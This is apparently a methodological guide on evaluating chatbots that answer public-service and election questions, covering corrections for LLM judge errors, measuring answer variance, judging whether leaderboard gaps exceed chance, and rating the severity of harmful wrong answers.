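| Grok 4.3 | 79.0% | 66 | 16 | 8 | 32 |

The counts in each row add up to 122 rather than 124. Vals AI doesn't explain the two missing criteria, but it calculates its percentages out of 124, which counts them as disagreements. Without them, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 82.0% of the criteria.

It won by one criterion over GPT 5.5 and by two over the others, too small a difference to show that it is the best judge. For comparison, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the experts on 67%, because the experts passed 82 of the 122. The kappa for Claude Opus 4.7 is 0.61.

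Overall agreement doesn't show which way a judge errs, so the tester also needs its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of criteria the experts passed that the judge also passed, here 67 out of 82, or 81.7%. Specificity is the share of criteria the experts failed that the judge also failed, here 33 out of 40, or 82.5%.

Four models from four companies produced nearly the same counts. If they disagreed with the experts about the same criteria, the problem may be the wording of those criteria or the experts' own grades. Vals AI doesn't report how often its experts agreed with each other. If two experts would agree on only 85% of criteria, a judge that agrees with the experts on 82% is almost as good as a second expert, but if they would agree on 97%, the judge is much worse.

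### Correcting the score

A judge with known error rates distorts scores in a predictable way, so a tester can partly undo the distortion. The method in Lee, Zeng and colleagues' *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) relies on a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. The judge passes most of the criteria that a system really meets, plus a few that it doesn't:

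> observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

GPT 5.5 has a published score of 60.9%. Its corrected score is (0.609 + 0.825 − 1) / (0.817 + 0.825 − 1), which is 0.434 / 0.642, or about 68%. Claude Opus 5, first on the October leaderboard with 76.9%, has a corrected score of about 93%.

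With these error rates, a perfect system would score about 82%, because the judge would wrongly fail the rest, and a system that met no criteria would still score 17.5%. Readers who assume a scale from 0 to 100 will therefore misjudge the results. In June, when the best model scored 71.7%, Vals AI said that people using AI "still get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time". Correcting for the judge's errors raises that score to 84%, which would mean the model missed about 16% of the criteria.

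The correction lowers scores below about 49% and raises those above it. The average for models with neither web search nor conversation falls from 28.2% to 17%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.2% in that condition, and its corrected score is −4%, which is impossible. The judge's error rates for those replies must have differed at least slightly from the rates used in the correction. A specificity of 85% instead of 82.5% would raise the corrected score to zero, and with only 40 failed criteria in the sample, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

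All-or-nothing scoring makes judge errors much more damaging. If the judge's errors were independent, a reply that meets all six of its criteria would pass all six only 30% of the time (0.817⁶). The errors probably aren't independent, so the real figure should be higher. Still, a team that publishes the share of fully correct replies should check the judge on whole replies as well as on single criteria.

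### Calculating an interval

A corrected score is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity behind it. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from the test with the uncertainty from the experts' sample. Leaving out some small adjustments, the formula is:

> standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the observed score, θ the corrected score, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The 230 published questions have roughly 1,470 criteria (n). In the validation sample, the experts passed 82 criteria (m₁) and failed 40 (m₀).

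For GPT 5.5, the three terms under the square root are 0.00016, 0.00038 and 0.00083. The square root of their sum is 0.037, and dividing by 0.642 gives a standard error of 5.8 points. The 95% interval is the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 56% to 79%. For Claude Opus 5, the full method with its adjustments gives 81% to 100%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the experts' sample, so adding questions to the test would hardly reduce it.

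Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the criteria as independent. The 122 criteria come from only 20 replies, and a judge that misreads a reply may grade several criteria wrong for that reply. If errors within a reply had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the effective sample size would fall by about half and the interval for GPT 5.5 would widen to 51% to 84%.

For GPT 5.5 itself, using the experts' grades alone would have worked better than correcting the judge's grades. All 20 replies in the sample came from that model, and the experts found that they met 67% of the criteria. The ordinary interval around that figure is narrower than the corrected one.

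| Method | Estimate for GPT 5.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 68% | 56% to 79% |
| Experts' grades alone | 67% | 59% to 76% |
| Experts' grades, adjusted with the judge's (PPI++) | 67% | 61% to 74% |

The method in the last row starts with the experts' pass rate for a sample of the model's replies. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on the whole test and its pass rate on the sample. The fraction is larger when the judge is better. Here it is about 0.6, so the estimate is 67.2 + 0.6 × (60.9 − 60.7), or 67.3%. The comparison is only illustrative, since the experts' sample comes from conversations without web search and the 60.9% comes from conversations with it.

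Narrowing the corrected interval takes a lot of expert time. With the same error rates, an interval of plus or minus eight points would need about 280 graded criteria, or 45 replies. Plus or minus five would need about 1,400, nearly as many as the published test contains, so grading the whole test by hand would take the experts little more work. For a strong system, the third term in the formula dominates, so the experts should look for more criteria that replies meet, while for a weak one they need more that replies fail. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and then deciding which kind to add.

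### When the judge treats models differently

The 93% for Claude Opus 5 depends on a bigger assumption: that the judge makes the same errors with that model's replies as with GPT 5.5's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when one set of replies has many more right answers than another, if the judge's decision depends only on whether the reply is right. But a judge may also respond to length, layout or confident wording, which vary from model to model.

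The assumption failed badly in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers from the academic test MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | True lead | Raw judge scores | One correction for both models | PPI++ for each model |
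|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology Gemma was the better model, but the judge scored it well below Qwen, and the shared correction more than doubled the error, from 17.5 points to 37.8. The correction applies the same formula to both models, so it can't change their order. It divides the gap between them by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Youden's J), so if the judge ranks them in the wrong order, the correction widens the gap. In biology the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's replies, hardly better than guessing, and 0.38 for Qwen's. A second judge produced the same reversal.

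The maths result is more worrying in one respect, because the shared correction produced a clear lead where there was practically none, even though the judge's J differed so little between the two models (0.40 and 0.52) that the difference could be chance. Checking the judge's error rates for each model will catch the worst cases, but it won't reliably show which of two closely matched models is better.

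The SNAP judge has a J of 0.64, higher than Mistral Large's in either subject, so a failure as bad as the biology one is less likely. But the correction widens the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 from 16 points to 25 based on only 20 replies, none of them from Claude Opus 5. If the judge is more lenient with Claude Opus 5, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%, that model's corrected score would be 80% instead of 93%. Vals AI also reports the same validation counts for the June version and version 1.1, although the scores changed substantially between the two, so the error rates may not apply to the current test.

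A judge may be lenient because of self-preference, a tendency to grade its own replies, or those of closely related models, higher than experts would. The SNAP judge is a Claude model, and Claude models held four of the top five places in October, though that may be because they are the best at the task.

The validation sample provides slight evidence against self-preference. One of the candidate judges, GPT 5.5, graded its own replies and passed 73 of the 122 criteria, while the other three judges passed 74, 70 and 74 and the experts passed 82. So GPT 5.5 didn't favour itself, at least in these 20 replies, but this can't rule out self-preference in Claude Opus 4.7. Vals AI could test that by having GPT 5.5 regrade the leading models' replies and having experts grade 20 replies from Claude Opus 5.

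Another precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the model being tested. GOV.UK Chat runs on a Claude model, and the documentation for *govuk chat evaluation*, the software for testing it, describes how to use Amazon's Nova models as judges. This reduces the risk of self-preference, but a Nova judge's grades still need checking against experts' grades.

Fiedler also recommends that a report based on a judge model state whether the scores are raw or corrected, and give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals. If the report compares models, it should also state whether the models shared one set of expert grades and how much the judge's J differed between them. When these figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of trying other corrections until one gives a convenient answer.

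The figures for the SNAP test indicate that the raw scores probably understate how well the better systems do, but they don't justify telling an agency that Claude Opus 5 gets 93% right.

### The judge in CitizenQuery-UK

Majithia and colleagues used a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the eleven models under test. They chose it because it was fast and easy to access, and cited earlier work in which models of its size did well at this kind of checking. The 2025 version of the project had used open models, GPT models and people as evaluators.

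With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B came third by mean score, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2 and o3. The researchers warn that self-preference may have raised its result, but note that studies disagree about how real the effect is. With three example answers in the prompt, it fell to eighth. A strong preference for its own replies should have helped it both times, so the fall is weak evidence against a large effect.

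The judge can also make the same mistakes as the models it grades. The Open Data Institute reports that Llama 3.1 8B, answering as a chatbot, wrongly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. As a judge, the model is supposed to rely on the expected answer rather than on what it learned in training. Only a human check can establish whether a model this small does so reliably.

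The researchers carried out such a check on 100 outputs from three stages of the process: detecting abstentions, splitting text into claims and verifying the claims. For the last stage they report "strong alignment" with human judgement but no agreement rate, sensitivity or specificity, so nobody can correct for the grader's errors. It is also unclear how many verification decisions they read. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3% if they read 100 decisions, or about 9% if they read about 33.

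People also found two or three fewer facts per text than the model did. The researchers argue that this bias cancels out because the same model splits both the expected answer and the reply into facts. That is true if the model adds the same number of extra facts to every text, but it probably adds more to a long reply than to a short expected answer, which would inflate the verbosity figure.

#### Do the scores add up?

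Claude Haiku 4.5's F1@K scores looked too high for replies with about 17 more claims than the expected answers, unless many claims overlapped or the judge was lenient. Even with perfect recall, a mean score of 0.87 requires the expected answers to support 77% of the claims in the replies. How surprising that is depends on how many facts the expected answers contain.

Majithia and colleagues don't publish fact counts. The expected answers average 499 characters, or about 80 words, and the three printed in full contain roughly 13, 8 and 6 facts when split by hand. The model splits answers more finely, so about ten facts per answer is a realistic estimate. The table also gives a lower and a higher estimate.

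| Facts in the expected answer | Claims in the reply | Supported claims | Supported claims per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 27 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 32 | 24 | 1.6 |

The supported claims outnumber the facts unless an expected answer has more than about 57 facts, which is too many to fit in 80 words. So the pattern doesn't depend on the assumption of ten facts.

The surplus of supported claims could come from replies that split one fact into several claims. For example, the expected answer about the theory test says that people can pay the fee "online or by card", and a reply could make three supported claims out of that by mentioning the fee and each way of paying it. But the human checkers rarely found overlapping claims, and without much overlap it is hard to get 21 supported claims out of ten facts. A lenient judge would produce the same numbers by accepting claims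 that are plausible, or even true, but absent from the expected answer. The averages may also be misleading if a minority of very long, low-scoring replies account for most of the surplus.

It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the judge is lenient, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. The Open Data Institute says it is releasing the code and dataset, which would let someone count the actual number of facts and claims for each question. A person could then read 100 claims that the judge marked as supported, taken from the replies with the largest surplus, and look for each one in the expected answer.

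A quicker test, which needs no experts, pairs each reply with the expected answer to a different question on the same topic. For example, a reply about booking a theory test is compared with the expected answer about renewing a licence. The judge should then find almost no claims supported. If it still accepts 30% of them, a person should read those claims, because any that the new expected answer doesn't contain are the judge's mistakes.

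## Measuring how much scores and answers vary

Even with a perfect grader, two very different chatbots can both score 80%. One answers the same 80% of questions correctly every time and always fails the rest. The other answers each question correctly 80% of the time. A developer can find and fill the first chatbot's gaps. With the second, two people in the same situation can ask the same question and get opposite answers.

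Scores and answers vary in at least five ways, and measuring each one requires changing one thing while keeping the others fixed. Published tests often report "variance" or "inconsistency" without separating these kinds of variation.

| Variation | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Between questions | The question | Chatbot, settings and date |
| Between runs | Nothing; the tester asks again in a new conversation | Exact wording, settings and hour |
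| Between wordings | How the person phrases the question | The facts given, the facts left out and the date |
| Between days | The date | Exact wording, with several runs each day |
| Between groups or places | The state, language or kind of person | The need behind the question, and the days of testing |

Each repeated run should start in a fresh conversation with any memory feature off, or the chatbot may copy its earlier reply. Runs should also use the settings that the public gets, including temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so its replies hardly change from run to run.

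Each wording needs several runs too. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers "Can I get food stamps with $10,000 saved?" five times out of five and "got 10k put by, any point applying for snap" four times out of five. That difference could easily be luck. A score of one out of five on the second wording would be much harder to attribute to luck. The wordings also have to mean the same thing. Adding a false premise changes the question and its right answer, so it doesn't test wording alone. Accuracy on false-premise questions is still useful to measure. *ai news preview* reports that, in a test of chatbots on the day's news, it ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4.

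### Ten questions, five runs each

In a hypothetical test, a chatbot answers ten SNAP questions five times each, and an expert marks every answer right or wrong.

| Questions | Right answers out of five |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 each |
| 6 and 7 | 4 each |
| 8 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 each |

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot ten questions, five times each, and it gets 35 of the 50 answers right, or 70%. Its result never changes on seven of the questions, including two it always gets wrong. A simple measure of consistency is the chance that two runs on the same question get the same mark, which here is 86%. A chatbot with a 70% chance of being right on every question would also average 70%, but two of its runs would agree only 58% of the time. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, the standard deviation of all 50 scores (roughly, how far they typically lie from the average) would be about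 0.46 for both chatbots. The standard deviation of pooled answers therefore can't show whether a chatbot is consistent.

The standard error of the 70% depends on what the tester wants to say. Treating the 50 answers as independent gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. This is too small for a claim about SNAP questions in general, because five answers to one question provide much less information than answers to five questions. The right calculation first averages the runs for each question:

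> standard error = standard deviation of the question averages / √(number of questions)

The ten averages are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.41, so the standard error is 0.41 / √10, or 13 percentage points, twice the naive figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 100%.

The tester can also split the variation into two parts. The average variance among the five answers to a question is 0.070. The variance of the question averages is 0.171, of which 0.070 / 5 comes from luck in the runs, leaving 0.157 for real differences between questions. With *n* questions and *r* runs of each:

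> standard error = √[ 0.157 / n + 0.070 / (n × r) ]

| Design | Answers to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 1 run | 10 | 15.1 points |
| 10 questions, 5 runs | 50 | 13.1 points |
| 25 questions, 2 runs | 50 | 8.8 points |
| 50 questions, 1 run | 50 | 6.7 points |

Running the same questions four more times reduces the standard error by only two points, while adding 40 new questions more than halves it. A team with a fixed grading budget should usually run the whole test once, then repeat perhaps 20 of the questions five times to measure consistency.

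Repeated runs are more useful when the questions are fixed. If a developer wants to know whether an update changed the chatbot's performance on these ten questions, differences between questions no longer matter, and the standard error is √(0.070 / 50), or 3.7 points. Both figures are correct, but anyone who reports the smaller one has to state that it applies only to the questions in the test.

### Many answers, few questions

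Criteria create the same problem as runs, because a chatbot that misunderstands a question will probably miss several of that question's criteria. If each question has *m* criteria, and results on the same question have a correlation of ρ, the correction is to multiply the naive standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ). With seven criteria and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by about two-thirds.

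The bootstrap estimates the standard error without the formula. Software draws 230 questions at random from the 230 in the test, allowing repeats and keeping all the criteria and runs of each question together. It recalculates the score, repeats this a thousand times, and takes the standard deviation of the thousand scores as the standard error. The same method works for CitizenQuery-UK, but the software should draw whole GOV.UK pages instead of single questions, because answers to questions written from the same page are likely to be right or wrong together.

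A test with many answers can be much less precise than its size suggests if those answers cover only a few facts. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports that 242 of 1,500 chatbot answers about 44 changed facts were outdated or wrong, an error rate of 16%. The standard error would be about one percentage point if every answer were independent, and 5.5 points if all the answers about a fact were right or wrong together. The actual standard error is between these values, and calculating it would require the results for each fact.

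Even a test that finds no errors leaves the true error rate uncertain. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search results on questions that American voters commonly ask. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, it found no errors in 402 answers. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent tries, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which for 402 is 0.7%. But the 402 answers came from only about 30 different questions, roughly ten in each of three states. Counting each question as one try puts the limit nearer 10% for other questions voters might ask. At least 79 of the answers were also just lists of links, which contain little that could be false.

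The improvement is probably real for the questions in both rounds. The autumn round included three questions in each of six states: how to register, when the primary was, and when the general election was. The later round repeated all three questions in three of those states, so it provides no evidence about the other three.

### What "high variance" means in CitizenQuery-UK

The F1@K scores in CitizenQuery-UK, which combine precision and recall, had standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.36 across models and prompts. Majithia and colleagues conclude that high variance and "long tails" undermine trust, and that the models' failures are unpredictable. The Open Data Institute told the public that the models had shown "extremely high variance", "demonstrating unreliability". Computer Weekly repeated the point in its headline, *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

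The standard deviations describe how scores differ from one question to the next. The study didn't test whether a model gives different answers when someone asks the same question twice. The researchers describe no repeated runs, and they set the temperature to zero, which suppresses most of the variation that repeated runs would reveal.

The standard deviations are also not especially high for scores of this kind. If each answer is marked either right (1) or wrong (0), a model that averages 0.81 has a standard deviation of 0.39, whatever the questions are. ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 0.81 without examples in its prompt and had a lower standard deviation of 0.33.

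The median score was 0.96, so half the answers scored at least that much. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, was only 0.10. Since no score can exceed 1, the lower quartile must lie between 0.86 and 0.90, so three-quarters of the answers scored at least 0.86. The overall average was 0.81, so the remaining quarter must have averaged far less.

If 15% of answers scored zero and the rest scored 0.96, the average would be 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.34, both very close to the published figures. If a fifth of the answers scored 0.25 and the rest 0.95, the average would be 0.81, but the standard deviation would be only 0.28. So many of the bad answers probably scored at or near zero. I inferred this from summary figures, and 15% is slightly too high. Given the published average and standard deviation, at most 14% of answers can have scored exactly zero, so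 some others must have scored low but above zero.

The same arithmetic gives different pictures for two other models.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower quartile | Most that could have scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 14% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.83 to 0.90 | 4% |

Kimi has a lower standard deviation than ChatGPT 5.2 but many more mediocre answers. Someone who chose between them by standard deviation would pick Kimi, whose typical answer is worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 has about the same lower quartile as ChatGPT 5.2 but far fewer very bad answers. Reporting the share of answers below a stated score, such as 0.5, would have made both differences obvious.

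#### Where the zeros could come from

A score of zero means that the judge found no claim in the reply that the expected answer supports. The reply may be wrong, or it may be right but cover points that the expected answer leaves out or use wording that the judge fails to match. The limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) on each reply could also cause a zero. A model that reasons before it answers could use all its tokens on reasoning and return nothing, though a reply cut off halfway would still earn credit for its opening.

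The token limit is unlikely to be the main cause, because ChatGPT 4o and 4.1, which don't reason before answering, have almost the same standard deviations as ChatGPT 5.2 and o3, all between 0.32 and 0.33. The researchers tested each model on 500 questions. If all four models scored zero on the same 60 or 70 questions, the expected answers or the judge would more likely be at fault than the models. Anyone with the scores for each question could check this quickly and then read the replies that scored zero.

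"Unreliable" is still a fair description from the user's side, because someone with one question about their tax can't tell whether it is among the 14%. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the failures belong to particular questions, asking again won't help, but better source documents or a referral on those topics would. If the failures came from chance, asking three times and comparing the replies would expose many of them. To find out which cause applies, a tester could ask each model 100 of the questions, ten times each, at the temperature the public product uses.

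### Answers that change overnight

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, repeated its questions. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity sets out its plan to ask the same questions every day and publish the results in full. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks. Staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Five models were tested, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026).

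Full Fact scores five qualities separately: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (whether an answer is balanced and helps people take part in public life). The models were accurate on many questions, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But some presented old figures as current or missed a change of policy, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

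Consistency and timeliness need separate scores because an outdated answer can be consistent. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks should get full marks for consistency and none for timeliness. The mistake about the four nations may be just as consistent. To find its cause, a tester could ask each question once with no nation named and once for each nation. If the chatbot is right about Scotland only when the person mentions living there, it can apply the rule but fails to ask where the person lives.

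Full Fact defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when someone asks in different ways. When the same question is asked every day, the answer may also vary by chance, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. If a chatbot has a fixed 20% chance of getting a question wrong, the probability that it answers wrongly one day and correctly the next is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Over ten weeks that would happen about 11 times, and each time it would look as if someone had fixed the fault.

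Results from several weeks help to distinguish an update from chance variation. Thirty days of wrong answers followed by 40 days of right ones suggest an update, while wrong answers scattered throughout the period suggest chance. To find out sooner, the tester can ask the most important questions five times a day. If one answer out of five is right on Sunday and all five are right on Monday, that suggests a real change, but the tester should check Tuesday's answers before reporting it.

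Five models answering 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce 7,700 answers. That is plenty for following change over time, but each model's overall accuracy would still be based on only 22 questions. If the question averages had a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the ten-question example, that accuracy would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. Full Fact's design is therefore much better suited to finding unstable and outdated answers than to ranking chatbots.

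Sometimes a product changes partway through a test. When States United Democracy Center tested Google's AI search results, it got written summaries averaging 225 words until the end of January 2026. Around 2 February, many of the results became plain lists of links. Summaries returned on a few later days in February, then disappeared again. Before the switch, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election website, but the lists had no text that could mention it.

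The change also ruined a planned comparison between an anonymous browser session and an account whose history showed distrust of elections. The researchers collected all 79 of the account's answers on or after 2 February, and every one was a list of links. As they acknowledge, nobody can therefore separate the effect of the account from the effect of the new format. If they had alternated between the session and the account on the same days from the start, the change would have affected both equally.

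### Differences between places and groups

A fair comparison between groups needs similar questions for each. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots for two weeks on questions about that day's news, with 25 new questions a day for each of six regional editions of the BBC. Accuracy was 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on the others, and every chatbot did worst on Hindi. With about 350 questions per region, a gap of ten points is too large to be due to chance. But the Hindi questions came from different articles, so harder stories may explain part of the gap. Translating the same questions into each language would show whether they do.

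In the voter study, results for the same question varied widely by state. When asked who was running for governor, the chatbots gave incomplete lists in 100% of answers about Arizona, 77.8% about Michigan and 44.4% about Pennsylvania. These percentages are consistent with as few as nine answers per state. Arizona also had at least nine declared candidates, with more still filing. The figures are good evidence that long, changing lists lead to incomplete answers, but they don't show that chatbots are less accurate about Arizona in general.

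#### Topics with two or three questions

Public Benefits Bench sorts its 230 published questions into 23 topics. Average scores across the 12 models in Vals AI's main study range from 86.1% for certification periods (how long a household can receive SNAP before renewing) to 41.2% for denials. Averages by the stage a person has reached with SNAP span only about 20 points, so Vals AI concludes that topic predicts difficulty far better than stage.

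That conclusion is weak because certification periods has only two questions and denials has only three. Replacing one of the two certification questions with one on which models average 40% would have put the topic's score at around 63%, near the middle of the table.

| Topics with | Number of topics | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 questions | 4 | 41.2% to 86.1% |
| 4 to 9 questions | 12 | 41.5% to 74.2% |
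| 10 or more questions | 7 | 54.8% to 66.2% |

The range narrows as the topics get larger, as it would by chance. Splitting any test into 23 small groups will give a wider spread than splitting it into seven large ones, even if the groups have nothing to do with difficulty. A rough calculation from the topic scores shows that a standard deviation of 20 points between questions, which is plausible when each question has six or seven criteria, would explain the whole spread without any real difference between topics. Some topics are surely harder than others, but these scores give little evidence of which ones.

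The overpayment and fraud stage has the lowest average of any stage, 41.5%, and seems to be the best candidate for a real weakness. The fraud topic has the same average and ranks second to last among the topics. Each has six questions, almost certainly the same six, so the two scores are a single piece of evidence. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for six questions is about eight points. The score is about two standard errors below the overall average, and one result that extreme would be unsurprising among 23 topics.

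Scores for individual states would be even shakier. The 230 questions cover 42 states, which leaves between five and six per state on average.

A test builder can print the number of questions beside each score and publish no separate score for a topic with fewer than about 20. Another option is shrinkage, which pulls the scores of small topics towards the overall average. Suppose questions within a topic have a standard deviation of 20 points and the true topic averages have a standard deviation of 6 points. The score for a topic with *n* questions then keeps n / (n + 11) of its distance from the overall average of 58.8%. The score for certification periods drops from 86.1% to about 63%, and the score for denials rises from 41.2% to about 55%. These adjusted scores are better guesses about how models would do on new questions, but an agency worried about denials would be better off writing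 20 more questions about them.

### Which gaps in the October ranking exceed chance?

By 12 October 2026, Vals AI had ranked 50 models on the same 230 questions. The leaderboard gives scores to two decimal places.

| Rank | Model | Score | Gap to first place | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% | – | $3.95 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% | 2.0 | $7.48 |
| 3 | Wonder Full | 73.8% | 3.2 | $4.64 |
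| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6% | 6.3 | $5.95 |
| 8 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 68.9% | 8.0 | $0.08 |

The standard error of Claude Opus 5's score would be 1.1 points if all of the roughly 1,470 criteria were independent, and 2.8 points if the criteria for each question always passed or failed together. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between criteria for the same question, the standard error is 1.8 points.

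When two models answer the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both scores, so some of the chance variation cancels out when the scores are compared. The best method is to subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, then calculate the standard error of those differences. Without the scores for each question, the correlation between the models' scores also has to be assumed. If it is 0.5, the standard error of the gap is also about 1.8 points, and the gap has to be larger than about 3.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If the models' scores were uncorrelated, the threshold would be five points.

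On that basis, the top three models are too close to separate, though Claude Opus 5 is ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and every model below it. Scores from fourth to fifteenth place range from 70.6% to 67.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro are less than two points apart, but Opus 5.5 costs more than 70 times as much per test.

The top model out of 50 usually got there partly through luck, so its score is more likely to fall than rise on new questions. Running the leading five models three more times would show how much their ranking depends on the particular conversation with the simulated client, and testing them on the other 229 questions in the dataset would show how much it depends on the choice of questions.

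Score gaps can mislead for reasons other than chance. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, almost ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which is far too large a gap to come from chance in the selection of questions. GPT-6 Sol may really be worse at this task, but judge errors or a setting that suits one model better could also contribute, and adding more questions wouldn't remove either.

Voting questions have produced much larger gaps between products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products across 63 election races. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), summarising NPR's coverage, says that Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot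 one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. We can't judge the precision of those rates from the number of answers alone, because many answers repeat the same question for different races or on different days. But even with only 50 distinct questions, the gap between one in three and one in ten would be about three standard errors, so the choice of chatbot did affect how accurate a voter's answers were.

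## Estimating how often answers could do harm

A voter who follows an inaccurate answer may lose their vote, or may lose nothing. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, gives examples of both from a test of six models on election rules. In Arizona, a voter has a few days to confirm a ballot signature that officials can't verify. Five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days after Election Day, but the 2026 rule allows only five calendar days. For the 3 November election, the deadline is Sunday the 8th rather than Tuesday the 10th, so a voter who waited until Monday would be too late. In Pennsylvania, every model wrongly warned, in English or Spanish, that officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or incorrect. Most voters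 who believed that would just check the date again.

The study classes both errors as "outdated", and a factual score can't separate them either. The very low scores in CitizenQuery-UK also don't show how much of the advice was dangerous. An answer with nothing false in it can still do harm by leaving something out, such as the 90-day deadline missing from the reply about fair hearings. Someone therefore has to rate an answer's consequences separately from its accuracy.

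### A severity scale

The rater assumes the person in the test case does what the reply suggests, then asks what they would lose and whether they could get it back. The following scale works for most civic questions.

| Level | What the person could lose | Can they undo it? | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | – | Someone earning exactly £12,570 pays no income tax (true, though tax starts just above that) |
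| 1 | A little time, or an unwelcome surprise | Yes, easily | Registering a company online costs £13 (it costs £100) |
| 2 | Money or weeks of effort | Yes, by repaying, reapplying or appealing | You can keep a winter fuel payment (the tax authority will reclaim it) |
| 3 | A benefit, a vote or an appeal | No, or only for the future | $10,000 in savings rules out SNAP in California (it usually doesn't) |
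| 4 | A home, life savings, liberty or legal status | No | Anyone may return another voter's ballot (in some states that can be a crime) |

A large error can do little harm. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes British civil servants on a Google AI summary that gave the wrong company fee to someone setting up a charity. The real fee is almost eight times higher, but the applicant will see it before paying. In the income tax example, the British consumer group Which? worried that the reply could mislead someone about when deductions begin, but at a tax rate of 20%, misjudging the threshold by a pound costs 20p.

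Evaluators should separately rate how likely the person is to act before anything corrects the error, using ratings such as "likely", "possible" or "unlikely". A form that displays the right fee makes harm unlikely. Harm is likely when the deadline is tomorrow, because there is no time to check, or when the reply is personal and confident. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* argues that the clearer and more personalised an answer is, the more reasonable it is to assume that the important interpretation has already happened.

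Raters can work out the severity of harm from the rules, but the chance that someone will act on a wrong answer is mostly a guess. Multiplying the two produces a number that looks more precise than it is, so it is better to publish them separately. Separate estimates also show which of the two a safeguard changes. According to the States United Democracy Center, Claude displays a banner that sends people with election questions to a nonpartisan voter service. The banner makes voters more likely to check the answer, which lowers the chance that they act on a wrong deadline but not the severity of the harm if they do.

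#### Discouraged claims and refusals

Wrongly discouraging a claim can do far more harm than wrongly encouraging one. A Californian who qualifies for the maximum SNAP benefit of $306 a month, but waits a year to apply because a chatbot said they were ineligible, loses $3,672. An applicant in Arkansas who is wrongly told they qualify loses an afternoon and gets a refusal letter. Similarly, the think tank Demos found chatbots wrongly telling people that they needed ID to vote in the Scottish election, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. A voter without ID who believed that might have stayed at home.

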